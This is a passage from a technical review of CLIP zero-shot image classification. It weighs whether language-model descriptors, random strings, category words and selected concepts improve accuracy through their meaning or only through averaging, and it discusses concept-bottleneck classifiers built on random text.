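Treating a prompt as the sum of its parts is only an approximation, and the interactions between the parts are not negligible. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP*, compared the bare class name with the class name in a template such as "a photo of a ..." on 11 datasets. The template raised average accuracy from 62.12% to 64.00%, yet 4.93% of all images went from right to wrong, so 6.81% must have gone from wrong to right. Since the template is the same for every class, its shift cannot change which class wins, and all these changes must come from interactions between the template and the class name. The template changed the outcome for almost 12% of images in total, so there are many errors that averaging over prompts could correct.

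Better templates seem to move the class embeddings without capturing new differences between the classes. *DEFTS* (2026) projects image embeddings onto the subspace spanned by the class prompt embeddings, averages them by class, and assigns each test image to the nearest class mean. The accuracy of this method measures how well the subspace separates the classes, regardless of where in it the prompt embeddings lie. This accuracy hardly changed from bare class names to "a photo of a ..." to hand-written templates, although zero-shot accuracy rose steadily.

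Putting the nonsense after the class name may also limit the damage it does. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) put copies of the sentence "This is a photo." in front of image captions, which moved the informative words further back without adding information. All four models they tested (CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2) became worse at matching images with captions. These models give more weight to early words, and WaffleCLIP's class name stays early because the random strings come after it. However, the captions in that test averaged 47 tokens (words or pieces of words), and WaffleCLIP prompts are much shorter, so the result may not carry over to them.

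Random characters also seem to have little consistent visual meaning for CLIP. People tend to match invented words such as "bouba" with round shapes and "kiki" with jagged ones. In *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (2025), a ViT version of CLIP could distinguish round shapes from jagged ones when given English adjectives, but it performed at chance when given invented words. This supports treating the effect of a random string as noise, at least for shape. Random dictionary words are different because each has a meaning, even if the combination has none.

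### Tests of the averaging explanation

Roth and colleagues tested their explanation by changing how the scores are combined and what text is used to vary the prompt. The table gives average accuracy (%) over 11 datasets with ViT-B/32.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name only | 55.01 |
| GPT-3 descriptors, highest score per class | 54.74 |
| 30 hand-written templates, mean score | 55.58 |
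| GPT-3 descriptors, mean score (DCLIP) | 56.05 |
| Random words and characters, mean score (WaffleCLIP) | 56.31 |

Scoring each class by its best-matching descriptor gave lower accuracy than using the plain class name. Roth and colleagues had reasoned that this method should help if descriptors worked by matching visible features. EuroSAT, the dataset of satellite images, accounts for much of the drop. Over the other ten datasets, accuracy was 56.50% with the best-matching descriptor, 56.44% with the class name alone and 57.32% with the mean over descriptors. Using only the best match therefore removed nearly all of the gain from averaging, but did not reduce accuracy below the class name's.

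However, descriptors could carry real information and still fail when the classifier takes the maximum score. The maximum selects the descriptor with the most favourable shift and interaction, so a class can win through one lucky phrase, and a class with a longer list has more chances to do so. On pets, though, the maximum was the most accurate of the three, at 88.03%, compared with 86.54% for the mean and 85.06% for the class name.

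Averaging also helps in a much stronger model. With SigLIP 2 on ImageNet, *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* reports 85.09% accuracy for the average of eight templates, 84.53% for the best single template, and 83.87% for choosing the class of the closest prompt. Templates such as "a origami ..." scored only about 80% alone, but including them in the average still improved its accuracy.

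The same experiments show that templates can interact erratically with class names. For the class "polecat", the origami template reached 84% accuracy and the next best only 52%, although ImageNet contains no origami polecats. Only 32% of the images labelled "polecat" have the right label, so the origami template's high score may have little to do with recognizing polecats.

*AutoCLIP* (Metzen, Saranrittichai and Mummadi, 2023) compares taking the mean and the maximum over prompts in a simulation without real images or text. It builds each prompt embedding from a random class vector, a random template vector and a random term for the interaction between them, much like the split above. The mean was more accurate when the interaction term was small, and the maximum was more accurate when it was large. The mean also performs better on real datasets, which is consistent with the interactions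 in the text encoder being fairly small.

#### Hand-written templates

Hand-written templates raised accuracy less than nonsense prompts did, though the two should work equally well if averaging is what helps. Roth and colleagues drew 30 templates at random from OpenAI's 80, to match WaffleCLIP's number of prompts. The templates gained 0.57 points over the plain class name, while WaffleCLIP gained 1.30 and was more accurate than the templates on nine of the 11 datasets. On pets, the templates lowered accuracy from 85.06% to 83.26%.

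Averaging alone does not explain why nonsense did better than hand-written templates. One possible reason is that "a tattoo of a ..." describes a kind of picture that the datasets rarely contain, so its interactions need not average out to zero. Every WaffleCLIP prompt, by contrast, begins "A photo of a ...". Hand-written templates can raise accuracy on ImageNet, the dataset OpenAI wrote them for. *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2025) reports ImageNet accuracy of 66.92% with "A photo of a ..." and 68.57% with all 80 templates, using ViT-B/16.

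#### Noise added to the embeddings

Roth and colleagues also tried varying the class embeddings directly instead of changing the prompt text. They drew 30 random points around the embedding of each plain class prompt from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere, and averaged over them. Accuracy matched that of the plain prompt when there was very little noise and fell when there was more, but no noise level improved it.

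They conclude that the variation has to enter through the text. A possible reason is that points scattered evenly around the plain embedding average back to it, including any error it contains, so they can at best match the plain prompt's accuracy. Random strings pass through the text encoder, and their average can lie elsewhere. The experiment shows that not every kind of noise helps, but it does not show why the average of the nonsense prompts is better.

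#### The number of prompts

If averaging explains the gains, the first few prompts should raise accuracy a lot and later ones only a little. WaffleCLIP fits this pattern. It came close to its full accuracy with only a few pairs of strings, and halving or doubling the usual 30 prompts made little difference.

Mehta and Harchaoui (2025) derive the same pattern mathematically in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*. In their analysis, one part of the error comes from using a limited sample of prompts and shrinks as the number grows. Another part, which they call prompt bias, measures how far the strategy for writing prompts departs from the way captions and classes are actually related, and more prompts of the same kind do not reduce it. For WaffleCLIP, this would mean that extra strings bring the mean vector closer to the average over all random strings, but that this average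 need not be the ideal one for the class.

The source of the prompts can matter a lot. One set of experiments used real captions of ImageNet photographs as prompts for three small CLIP-type models, in tasks with 50 classes each. About ten captions per class matched 18 standard templates, and accuracy kept rising up to about 100 captions. In one case the gain was almost 15 points, far more than any gain from random strings. With prompts from the language model Llama 3, accuracy levelled off at about 20 prompts per class for flowers and aircraft and about 60 for textures. For flowers, the single prompt "a photo of a ..., a type of flower" often beat the average of the generated ones.

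WaffleCLIP's result with a single pair of strings is harder to explain by averaging. One pair already beat the plain class name, even though averaging two prompts reduces the variation in the interactions by only 29%. Perhaps a typical nonsense prompt is a better wording than "A photo of a ..." for these datasets. If so, part of the gain would remain without averaging.

### Evidence that averaging is not the whole explanation

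Shared text can help even with one prompt per class. Roth and colleagues asked GPT-3 for a category word that covers all the classes in a dataset, and put it in the prompt, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle." Without averaging, this raised accuracy over the eight main datasets from 57.34% to 58.96%, more than either DCLIP or WaffleCLIP achieved. Three of the eight datasets had no suitable category word and contributed nothing to the gain.

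Because every class gets the same word, the shift it causes on its own cancels out, and the gain has to come from interactions between the word and the class names. The word's meaning is an obvious source of these interactions. In a dataset of pets, "breed" suggests that "boxer" means the dog and not the athlete. The wrong category often lowers accuracy, as when "bird" reduced accuracy on dishes from 82.59% to 79.86%. But "food" raised accuracy on satellite images to 47.81%, almost as high as the 48.86% with "land use".

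An and colleagues compared correct descriptions with nonsense more directly by altering ImageNet's pictures in 13 ways, such as turning them upside down or blurring them, and adding the same text to every class prompt. A random string such as "iaYo5n0Dli7" raised accuracy by 0.64 points on average. A false description, such as "upright" for an upside-down picture, raised it by 0.57, and a correct one by 1.16. Nonsense therefore reproduced a little over half of the gain, and the rest depended on the text being true. The pattern varied across alterations, and on brightened pictures the random string did better than the correct description.

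Even with nonsense prompts, a weighted average can be more accurate than a plain one. For each image, Metzen and colleagues gave more weight to the prompt templates that matched it better. This improved on the plain average in 840 of 990 comparisons across models, datasets and numbers of prompts. The mean gain in accuracy was 0.61 points for WaffleCLIP's random strings, 0.40 for hand-written templates and 0.29 for DCLIP's descriptors.

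When all classes share the same endings, changing the weights doesn't change the class parts, and the shifts still cancel. The improvement must therefore come from the interactions, so they contain some usable information about the image.

#### Changed predictions and combined prompts

Roth and colleagues present two further results as evidence that generated descriptors do something that random text does not. One is that GPT-3's descriptors change more predictions, which they call a structural difference between the two kinds of text. But DCLIP gives each class its own list, so its shifts do not cancel, and even meaningless text would change more predictions if used this way. Counting the predictions that change when each class gets its own random list would show how many changes are due to meaning, but they report counts only for DCLIP and WaffleCLIP.

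The other is that random and generated descriptors work better together. For ViT-B/32, the paper's text compares 58.57% for plain WaffleCLIP with 60.21% for random and GPT-3 descriptors combined with category words. But WaffleCLIP with category words and no GPT-3 descriptors already averages a reported 59.47%, so the GPT-3 descriptors add 0.74 points.

Even this figure is probably too high, because the eight individual results behind the 59.47% have a mean of 59.68%, which would reduce the gain to 0.53 points. The same comparison gives 0.53 points on ViT-L/14 and 0.51 on ResNet50. On ViT-B/32, most of the gain comes from EuroSAT, where accuracy rose by 3.13 points. Accuracy on each of the other four datasets with category words changed by less than 0.4 points. On the three additional datasets of flowers, aircraft and cars, adding the descriptors lowered average accuracy from 51.78% to 51.67%.

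A half-point gain from adding GPT-3's descriptors is also weak evidence that their meaning helps, because averaging works better when the prompts make different errors. On ViT-L/14, WaffleCLIP's mixture of random words and random characters was more accurate than either alone, though neither describes the classes. GPT-3's descriptors could add the same kind of variety.

#### Datasets where averaging barely helps

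The benefit of averaging also depends on the dataset. *Embracing Diversity* (2024) tests the methods on eight other image datasets, including some with household objects from different parts of the world and some with broad categories. Averaged over the eight, accuracy was 73.22% for plain CLIP, 72.65% for DCLIP and 73.36% for WaffleCLIP. Random strings raised accuracy on five datasets and lowered it on three. The paper argues that a single vector represents some classes poorly because their members look so different. Averaging more prompts cannot fix this, since the result is still a single vector.

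*Follow-Up Differential Descriptions* (2023) first finds the classes that CLIP is likely to confuse for a given image, then adds descriptions of how they differ. It reports that descriptions help only if they distinguish the ambiguous classes. But Ma points out that this method can use hundreds of thousands of descriptions per class, each combined with the class name, so its gains could come from the information in the descriptions, from averaging over so many prompts, or from both.

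## Testing descriptors without the class name

When every prompt contains the class name, nobody can tell whether a gain in accuracy comes from what the descriptors mean. Ma raises this objection to DCLIP and the methods that followed it. Each extra prompt adds another variant of the class name, and averaging over these variants improves accuracy even when the added text is nonsense.

Ma's solution uses the class name only once. The usual prompts for "apple pie" would all name the dish and add a feature, such as its crust. In Ma's test, one prompt is "An image of apple pie." and each of the others is only a feature, such as "crispy brown crust". A random string can't vary the class name because the two never appear in the same prompt.

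If $t_c$ is the prompt with the class name and $D(c)$ is the list of descriptors without it, the score of class $c$ is

$$s(c,x)=w\,\phi(t_c,x)+\frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d\in D(c)}\phi(d,x)$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the class name counts. With a very large $w$, the classifier behaves like plain CLIP, and with $w=0$ it uses only the descriptors. Ma's printed formula also divides each score by the number of texts for the class, which does not change the prediction when every class has the same number of texts.

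### Selecting descriptors with labelled images

Ma compares the lists as a language model wrote them with lists that a selection procedure builds for each test image:

1. Plain CLIP ranks the classes by their names alone, and the top three become the candidates.
2. All the descriptors for the dataset go into one pool, with no record of which class each came from.
3. For every class $a$ and descriptor $d$, the procedure averages CLIP's similarity between $d$ and a sample of labelled training images of $a$. This average is $S_{a,d}$.
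4. For each candidate, it calculates how far each descriptor's average lies above the averages for the two rivals, and keeps the five descriptors with the largest lead.
5. It scores the test image with the formula above and picks the best of the three candidates.

The lead in step 4 is

$$\Delta(a,d)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a'\neq a}\big(S_{a,d}-S_{a',d}\big)$$

where $a'$ runs over the other two candidates. In Ma's example, "sailing through the air" might separate an albatross from a penguin, while "is a seabird" would not, because it fits both. A class can therefore have different descriptors for different images, depending on its rivals.

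Ma calls the method training-free because it adjusts no weights, but Step 3 needs labelled images, which DCLIP does not. With the class name restored to every prompt, accuracy on the bird dataset CUB was 54.00% using five labelled images per class and 55.82% using 20. The main test with class names on the satellite images of EuroSAT used 1,000 labelled images per class.

### Accuracy with the descriptors alone

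The next table gives ViT-B/32's accuracy (%) with the class-name weight at zero. Ma got the descriptors by asking Llama 3 for features that distinguish each class from the ones CLIP confuses it with. For comparison, the last two columns give plain CLIP's accuracy and a third of that figure.

| Dataset | Randomly assigned | Assigned by Llama 3 | Selected with labels | Class name only | One third of that |
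|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.08 | 11.65 | 50.16 | 61.87 | 20.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.06 | 10.69 | 43.98 | 54.74 | 18.2 |
| CUB | 0.43 | 3.47 | 41.53 | 51.69 | 17.2 |
| EuroSAT | 11.61 | 28.11 | 43.24 | 40.92 | 13.6 |
| Places365 | 0.11 | 21.36 | 36.36 | 39.01 | 13.0 |
| DTD | 2.45 | 17.77 | 43.09 | 43.09 | 14.4 |
| Flowers102 | 1.01 | 3.19 | 51.52 | 62.81 | 20.9 |

Llama 3's descriptors contain visual information about their classes. On ImageNet they are about 150 times as accurate as the same kind of descriptor assigned at random, and on CUB about eight times. But their accuracy on CUB is 3.47%, which is very low for text meant to explain how a classifier tells 200 bird species apart.

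Ma concludes from the much higher figures in the fourth column that descriptors work if they are well selected. However, the selected descriptors were tested on an easier task, because the class name had already been used to narrow the choice to three candidates. On ImageNet, the class name ranks the right class first 61.87% of the time, so the right class is among the three at least that often, and a random choice among them would be right at least 20.6% of the time. Llama 3's own lists score well below this, and random assignment scores 0.08%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among all 1,000 classes, so both must have been tested on all the classes.

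Using the selected descriptors to choose among CLIP's three candidate classes is much more accurate than choosing at random, which could never exceed 33.3%. But taking CLIP's first candidate gives 61.87% on ImageNet, and choosing by descriptor instead lowers accuracy by 11.7 points. The loss is 10.2 points on CUB and 11.3 on flowers. The exceptions are DTD, where the descriptors match the class name's ranking, and EuroSAT, where they improve on it.

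Ma tested whether the restriction to three candidates explains the gains by evaluating GPT-3's original descriptors with and without it. Accuracy on ImageNet was 61.99% either way, and accuracy on the other datasets changed by at most 0.11 points. An appendix to the extended version of the paper reports an equally small effect for random assignments. But these comparisons use the best class-name weight for each method. At such a weight, the class name already keeps most predictions among its own top candidates, so restricting the choice to them changes little. The comparisons don't show how the restriction would affect accuracy at a weight of zero, where it would be the class name's only influence.

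### Selecting from random characters

Ma's main results use the weight that gave the highest accuracy, which slightly inflates every method's accuracy. One of the pools in these tests is labeled "Random" in the published paper and "Random Characters" in the extended version, so it consists of strings like WaffleCLIP's, with no words in them. The selection procedure treated these strings like any other descriptors.

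| Dataset | Class name only | GPT-3's own lists | Selected from random characters | Selected from GPT-3's descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.87 | 61.99 | 62.18 | 62.57 |
| ImageNetV2 | 54.74 | 55.09 | 55.22 | 55.48 |
| CUB | 51.69 | 51.79 | 52.31 | 53.80 |
| EuroSAT | 40.92 | 43.31 | 40.82 | 49.89 |
| Places365 | 39.01 | 39.91 | 40.44 | 42.64 |
| DTD | 43.09 | 43.09 | 44.73 | 47.23 |
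| Flowers102 | 62.81 | 62.97 | 66.12 | 66.37 |

The selected random strings beat GPT-3's lists on six of the seven datasets. They produced 93% of the gain from selected descriptors on flowers and 29% on CUB. Averaging over variants of the class name can't explain these results, because the strings appear without the class name.

Random words can probably match LLM-generated concepts because labelled images are used to select them. CLIP turns every string into an embedding, and by chance a few strings will score slightly higher on photographs of clematis than on photographs of columbine. Given enough strings and labelled photographs, the selection procedure can find them. The selected strings then work as a crude trained classifier, even if their meanings have nothing to do with the flowers.

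Once the class name has its single prompt, GPT-3's own lists add only 0.12 points on ImageNet, 0.10 on CUB and nothing on DTD. Ma also ran the test with ALIGN, another image-text model, and found that descriptors assigned by a language model and descriptors assigned at random differed by at most 0.35 points on any dataset. On flowers, the random assignment was slightly better. Most of the information that descriptors provide on their own thus seems to be information CLIP already gets from the class name.

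When the class name was added back to every prompt, five selected descriptors per class beat WaffleCLIP's 30 random strings on five of the seven datasets, including by 5.67 points on DTD and 3.51 on CUB. On ImageNet they scored 61.59%, lower than both WaffleCLIP and the class name alone. Ma suspects that the varied backgrounds in ImageNet's photographs distort the selection of descriptors.

On the same five datasets, selected descriptors also beat the average over GPT-3's lists when the classifier used only the best-matching descriptor of each class. The margin was 3.15 points on CUB and 9.81 on EuroSAT. This classifier does no averaging, so the gain from selection must come from something else, possibly the labels.

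### Selecting descriptors from a larger vocabulary

Gare and colleagues removed the class name from the prompts, using the ResNet50 version of CLIP. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.47% with the class name followed by GPT-3's descriptors to 15.50% with the descriptors alone. They attribute the accuracy to the class name. The drop doesn't prove this, since removing the most informative text would lower accuracy even if the descriptors also contributed. But it does show how poorly the descriptors predict the class without its name.

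Their remedy resembles Ma's, but it compares all 1,000 classes instead of three. They score labelled images against a pool of descriptors, train a linear classifier on the scores, and keep the descriptors with the highest weights for each class. They tried GPT-3's descriptors and a larger pool from two public collections of visual attributes, VAW and LSA.

| Descriptors, without the class name | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
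|---|---|
| GPT-3's own lists | 15.50 |
| Five per class, selected from GPT-3's descriptors | 19.40 |
| Five per class, selected from VAW and LSA | 23.80 |
| No limit, weighted, from GPT-3's descriptors | 18.06 |
| No limit, weighted, from VAW and LSA | 45.53 |

The last two rows use 16 labelled images per class. In Gare and colleagues' results, vocabulary seems to matter at least as much as selection, although they credit the improvement to selection and say that vocabulary is not the cause. Selecting from GPT-3's pool adds 3.9 points, and changing the pool adds another 4.4. Without a limit on the number of descriptors, changing the pool adds 27.5 points. That last version learns a weight for each descriptor, so it is also close to a trained concept bottleneck.

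Accuracy also depends on the number of labelled images. With the larger pool and no limit, it rose from 23.17% with one labelled image per class to 45.53% with 16. The paper describes the method as conditioning descriptors on images, but for classification it also needs those images' class labels.

Adding the class name back to the prompts removes most of the difference in accuracy. Five selected descriptors per class beat GPT-3's lists by 3.9 points without the name, but only by 59.53% to 59.47% with it. Using 100 descriptors per class raises accuracy to 60.80%, but averaging over more prompts could explain that gain by itself. Because the class name can hide differences between descriptors, Gare and colleagues recommend that any paper offering descriptors as explanations also report accuracy without the name.

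Descriptors can be more useful when CLIP doesn't recognize the class name. On iNaturalist, where classes are species labelled with scientific names, plain CLIP reached 3% accuracy. Descriptors selected using a few labelled images per class raised this to 7.25%, even though most of the roughly 600 descriptors in the pool described people.

### Nonsense chosen for accuracy

A search guided by labelled images can also find useful wording that has no visual meaning. In *Descriptor and Word Soups*, Liao, Tsiligkaridis and Kulis (2023) built chains of ordinary English words and attached the same chains to every class name. Their algorithm adds a word to a chain whenever this raises accuracy on a small set of labelled ImageNet pictures. They call a set of these chains a "word soup".

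The table shows some results on ImageNet with ViT-B/16. The first two chains came from the algorithm, and the last two are random. The middle columns give the average cosine similarity between an image and its correct class, and between an image and the wrong classes.

| Text after the class name | Correct class | Wrong classes | Difference | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.301 | 0.173 | 0.128 | 67.1 |
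| "similar vary mention etc." | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.131 | 69.1 |
| "separately aspects adopted." | 0.315 | 0.181 | 0.134 | 69.2 |
| "soviet vbulletin inexpensive." | 0.320 | 0.195 | 0.125 | 62.0 |
| "ideal ips filename." | 0.314 | 0.196 | 0.118 | 59.7 |

All four chains raise the similarity to the correct class, but the two random ones raise the similarity to wrong classes even more. The best and worst chains differ by 9.5 points of accuracy although neither describes anything, so the choice of words can greatly affect accuracy for reasons other than their meaning.

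The chosen chains also helped on datasets whose labels were not used to choose them. Across ten other datasets, accuracy averaged 65.02% with the class name alone, 65.42% with GPT-3's descriptors, 65.58% with WaffleCLIP and 67.03% with eight chains chosen on ImageNet. Much of the chains' lead over WaffleCLIP comes from EuroSAT, and without that dataset it falls from about 1.5 points to 0.6. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up explainability for accuracy.

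They also applied the algorithm to GPT-3's descriptors, again giving every class the same text. One descriptor chosen on the pet dataset was "which is a medium-sized, short-haired cat". Added to every breed, including the dogs, it raised accuracy on pets from 88.4% to 91.4%, while the hand-written "a type of pet" reached 89.0%. On ImageNet, the same cat phrase lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and on pets, "which is a boat with sails" lowered it by 6.9. The cat phrase was false for every dog, but it fit the general subject of the pet dataset.

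### Meaningful text chosen without labels

Roth and colleagues' category words give CLIP the general subject more directly. Choosing these words required no labelled images, and they helped most on EuroSAT. Roth and colleagues tried each dataset's word on the other datasets to test whether its meaning mattered.

| Dataset | No word | "bird" | "land use" | "place" | "food" | "breed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
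| CUB | 51.28 | **52.23** | 52.62 | 51.47 | 52.47 | 51.50 |
| EuroSAT | 40.78 | 41.89 | **48.86** | 40.61 | 47.81 | 44.19 |
| Places365 | 39.12 | 37.65 | 38.71 | **39.31** | 38.12 | 37.28 |
| Food101 | 82.59 | 79.86 | 81.98 | 83.35 | **84.66** | 79.41 |
| Oxford Pets | 85.06 | 83.65 | 82.42 | 79.91 | 83.54 | **86.73** |

Bold figures mark each dataset's own word, which gave the highest accuracy on four of the five datasets. Average accuracy across the table is 59.77% without a word, 62.36% with the dataset's own word and 59.42% with a wrong word. Excluding EuroSAT, the dataset's own word raises average accuracy by 1.2 points and a wrong word lowers it by 1.1.

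This is good evidence that meaning can help, because all the prompts have the same form, each class has only one, and labels don't influence the choice. Roth and colleagues also found that the right category raised the similarity between images and ambiguous class names such as "boxer" and "oysters" by up to 13%. The birds are an exception, since "land use" and "food" both helped more than "bird". On EuroSAT, "food" produced most of the gain that "land use" did, so even a clear improvement there is weak evidence about the meaning CLIP assigns to a word.

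Unlabelled images can also help choose useful text to share across class prompts. Gare and colleagues identified the descriptors that scored higher on average for a new dataset than for ImageNet, then put the top five into templates such as "A cartoon photo of a ...". Compared with "A photo of a ...", this raised accuracy from 33.30% to 35.31% on sketches and from 56.20% to 59.29% on artistic renditions. Averaging five templates may explain part of the gain.

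Category words and templates clarify the class name or the type of picture, but they are the same for every class, so they cannot explain why a classifier chose "waffle" over "pancake". Explaining that choice requires text that differs between classes, as in *Follow-Up Differential Descriptions*.

The method in that paper, FuDD, prompts GPT-3.5 for captions that express the visual differences between two candidate classes for an image. For two seabirds, the captions included "A photo of a black-footed albatross, with a yellow bill" and "A photo of a laysan albatross, with a pink bill". The prompt contains the names of the candidates but no image or label.

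Over 12 datasets, FuDD was more accurate than ordinary descriptors from the same language model by an average of 1.44 points with ViT-B/32 and 2.41 points with a high-resolution ViT-L/14. The average gain with ViT-L/14 falls to 1.36 points without EuroSAT, where the ordinary descriptors lowered accuracy from 56.82% to 46.69% and FuDD reached 60.64%.

A more direct test compares captions that distinguish the candidates with descriptions that do not. The distinguishing captions scored higher on all nine datasets with both models, by an average of 1.0 points on ViT-B/32 and 0.9 on ViT-L/14. Every text in this test contains the class name, so both sets should benefit from averaging.

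FuDD was also more accurate than WaffleCLIP's random strings on all seven datasets in Ma's comparison with ViT-B/32, by an average of 1.3 points (range 0.8 to 1.9). It used up to 1,842 prompts per class, compared with WaffleCLIP's 30. But doubling WaffleCLIP's prompts had made little difference, so the number of prompts probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Separating meaning from selection

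To show that meaning helps, an experiment has to treat nonsense text the same way as the real descriptors. If the real descriptors were selected using labelled images, the nonsense should be too, from the same number of candidates and with the same number of texts per class. Comparing selected descriptors with unselected ones measures the benefit of selection, whatever the text means.

Ma's pool of random characters allows this comparison, although Ma does not use it this way. When both pools went through the same selection, GPT-3's descriptors did better than random characters on all seven datasets. The advantage was 9.07 points on EuroSAT, between 1.5 and 2.5 on CUB, Places365 and DTD, and below 0.4 on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and flowers. It averaged 2.3 points, or 1.2 without EuroSAT. If the two pools were similar in size, this advantage is the part of the gain that depends on real language.

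However, real language can help even when it isn't true of the class. The selection procedure favors phrases that score higher on one class than on its rivals, whether or not they fit the class. Some of Ma's published examples are sensible, such as "road markings" for a highway and "chestnut-colored flanks" for the bay-breasted warbler. But the procedure also chose "skaters wearing figure skates" for a ballroom, "bushy eyebrows and beard" for the Bengal cat and "stretchy and flexible" for stained surfaces. Such phrases may pick up real differences between the images, such as a wide open floor, but a reader who took them literally would be misled about what the classifier had detected.

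Descriptors can still contain the class name after it is removed from the template. In the examples, the list for "ski slope" contains "ski slopes", and the list for "bridge" contains "ornamental bridges". Gare and colleagues deleted descriptors containing class names before selecting from their pools.

They did not repeat their selection of five descriptors per class with random strings, so it is unclear how much of their gain from 15.50% to 19.40% random strings would also produce. They did test random strings in a linear classifier trained on the scores of 1,024 texts at once. It reached 71.05% on ImageNet with real descriptors and 65.37% with random strings. So with enough labelled images and enough texts, random strings do far better than GPT-3's descriptors do on their own.

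## Random words as the concept layer of a trained classifier

Yan and colleagues found that random English words work almost as well as GPT-3's phrases in a trained concept bottleneck, provided there are several hundred of them. This is because an image's scores against a few hundred words or phrases can preserve nearly everything in its embedding that a linear classifier uses, whatever the text means. Averaging over variants of the class name cannot explain the result, because the phrases are scored without the class name.

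### Accuracy with random words and near-synonyms

Yan and colleagues used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, whose embeddings have 512 dimensions. They trained some classifiers on CLIP's scores for visual features that GPT-3 had listed for the classes, and others on CLIP's scores for random phrases of one to five English words.

The table gives accuracy (%) with 4 and with 512 phrases in total, shared by all classes in the dataset. ImageNet Animals consists of the 397 animal classes in ImageNet.

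| Dataset | Random words, 4 | GPT-3, 4 | Random words, 512 | GPT-3, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 2.42 | 12.98 | 64.79 | 67.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.26 | 60.30 | 92.81 | 93.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17 | 16.13 | 77.40 | 77.55 |
| Flowers | 3.33 | 28.92 | 90.20* | 90.78* |
| Food101 (dishes) | 7.79 | 16.23 | 82.65* | 82.50* |
| Oxford Pets | 14.31 | 28.07 | 83.61* | 86.01* |
| Stanford Cars | 5.06 | 13.41 | 75.09 | 75.13 |
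| ImageNet Animals | 3.78 | 8.81 | 75.12 | 75.75 |

An asterisk marks datasets for which GPT-3's list apparently had fewer than 512 phrases. For those datasets, both classifiers used as many phrases as the list contained.

With the larger number of phrases, random words average 80.21% and GPT-3's phrases 81.13%. With four phrases, the averages are 9.77% and 23.11%. At the larger number, the widest gap among the eight datasets is 2.85 points, on CUB with 512 phrases, although Yan and colleagues describe random words as performing equally well there. The gap is 2.40 points on pets and less than one point on each of the other datasets.

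The experiments on CUB also used numbers of phrases between these extremes. Cutting the random phrases from 512 to 256 reduced accuracy only slightly, but with 64 it fell sharply. Near-synonyms, made of one to three random colours followed by "wings", did worse than random words when there were many phrases and better when there were few.

Yan and colleagues point out that wing colours alone can hardly distinguish 200 species of bird, however many combinations the list contains. But wing colour does differ between birds, so a few phrases about it are more useful than a few random words. The subject of the phrases therefore seems to matter when the list is short.

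The results with few phrases also depend on how the researchers chose them. Eight GPT-3 phrases drawn at random gave 7.02% on CUB, while the four in the table gave 12.98%. Yan and colleagues must have picked those four with their search method, which uses class labels, and they describe no such selection for the random words. This selection probably explains part of the large gap with four phrases.

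Training the classifier affects accuracy far more than the choice between GPT-3's phrases and random words. On Stanford Cars, Yan and colleagues got 5.42% accuracy using GPT-3's phrases without class names or training. With a trained classifier, accuracy was 75.13% for the phrases and 75.09% for random words.

The trained classifier also seems to need the scores of phrases that match the image poorly. When Yan and colleagues kept only the 32 highest scores for each image and set the rest to zero, accuracy was 49.43% on CUB and 65.86% on CIFAR-100, well below the results with all 512 scores.

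### Random vectors in place of text

Random words still have meanings, and many of them appeared in CLIP's training data. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) removed text entirely. They filled each concept's vector with random numbers from a normal distribution, scaled it to length one, and multiplied the image features by it. They trained only the final linear layer.

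In their main experiment, on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of a classifier with no concept layer. They also tested concept layers built from real concepts, taken from GPT-3, ConceptNet (a database of general knowledge) and Broden (a collection of images with labelled visual concepts). The real concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random vectors.

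The pattern was the same on CUB, CIFAR-10 and Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. For CUB and Elements, the image features came from networks trained without text, so the effect does not depend on CLIP's language training.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the image features from the random scores. Its error fell steadily as they added vectors. The scores are therefore the image features in a different form, and the final layer can use them much as it would use the originals.

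Random phrases have since served as a baseline for newer designs, for example in *Concept Flow Models* (2026).

### Rewriting a classifier in terms of concept scores

Let $x$ be the image embedding, with $d$ numbers, and let $T$ be a table with $k$ rows, each of which is the embedding of one concept. The concept scores are then $s=Tx$. A linear probe gives a class the score $w^{\top}x+b$, where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. A classifier trained on concept scores, with weights $v$, gives the class the score

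$$v^{\top}s+b=v^{\top}Tx+b=(T^{\top}v)^{\top}x+b$$

So the concept classifier is also a linear classifier on the image embedding, with weight vector $T^{\top}v$, a weighted sum of the concepts' embeddings. It makes the same predictions as the probe if training finds a $v$ for which $T^{\top}v=w$.

Such weights exist for every $w$ if the list contains $d$ linearly independent directions, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For ViT-B/32, $d$ is 512. Any two lists with 512 independent directions therefore allow the same set of classifiers, even if one list describes birds and the other is gibberish. Neither list can produce a classifier that beats the best linear probe, since every concept classifier is itself a linear classifier on the embedding.

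An example with three dimensions shows how this works. Suppose the image embedding consists of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and three meaningless phrases happen to have the embeddings $(1,1,0)$, $(0,1,1)$ and $(1,0,1)$. For simplicity, these are not scaled to length one. The scores are

$$s_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad s_2=x_2+x_3,\qquad s_3=x_1+x_3$$

If the best classifier for some class uses $x_1-x_2$, none of the three scores measures this difference. But subtracting the second score from the third gives

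$$s_3-s_2=(x_1+x_3)-(x_2+x_3)=x_1-x_2$$

The weights $(0,-1,1)$ therefore reproduce the classifier exactly. Training can find them from labelled images without any information about what the phrases mean.

Without the third phrase, exact reproduction is impossible. If the three features are uncorrelated and each has a mean of zero and a variance of one, the best remaining weights are $\tfrac13$ and $-\tfrac23$:

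$$\tfrac13 s_1-\tfrac23 s_2=\tfrac13(x_1-x_2-2x_3)$$

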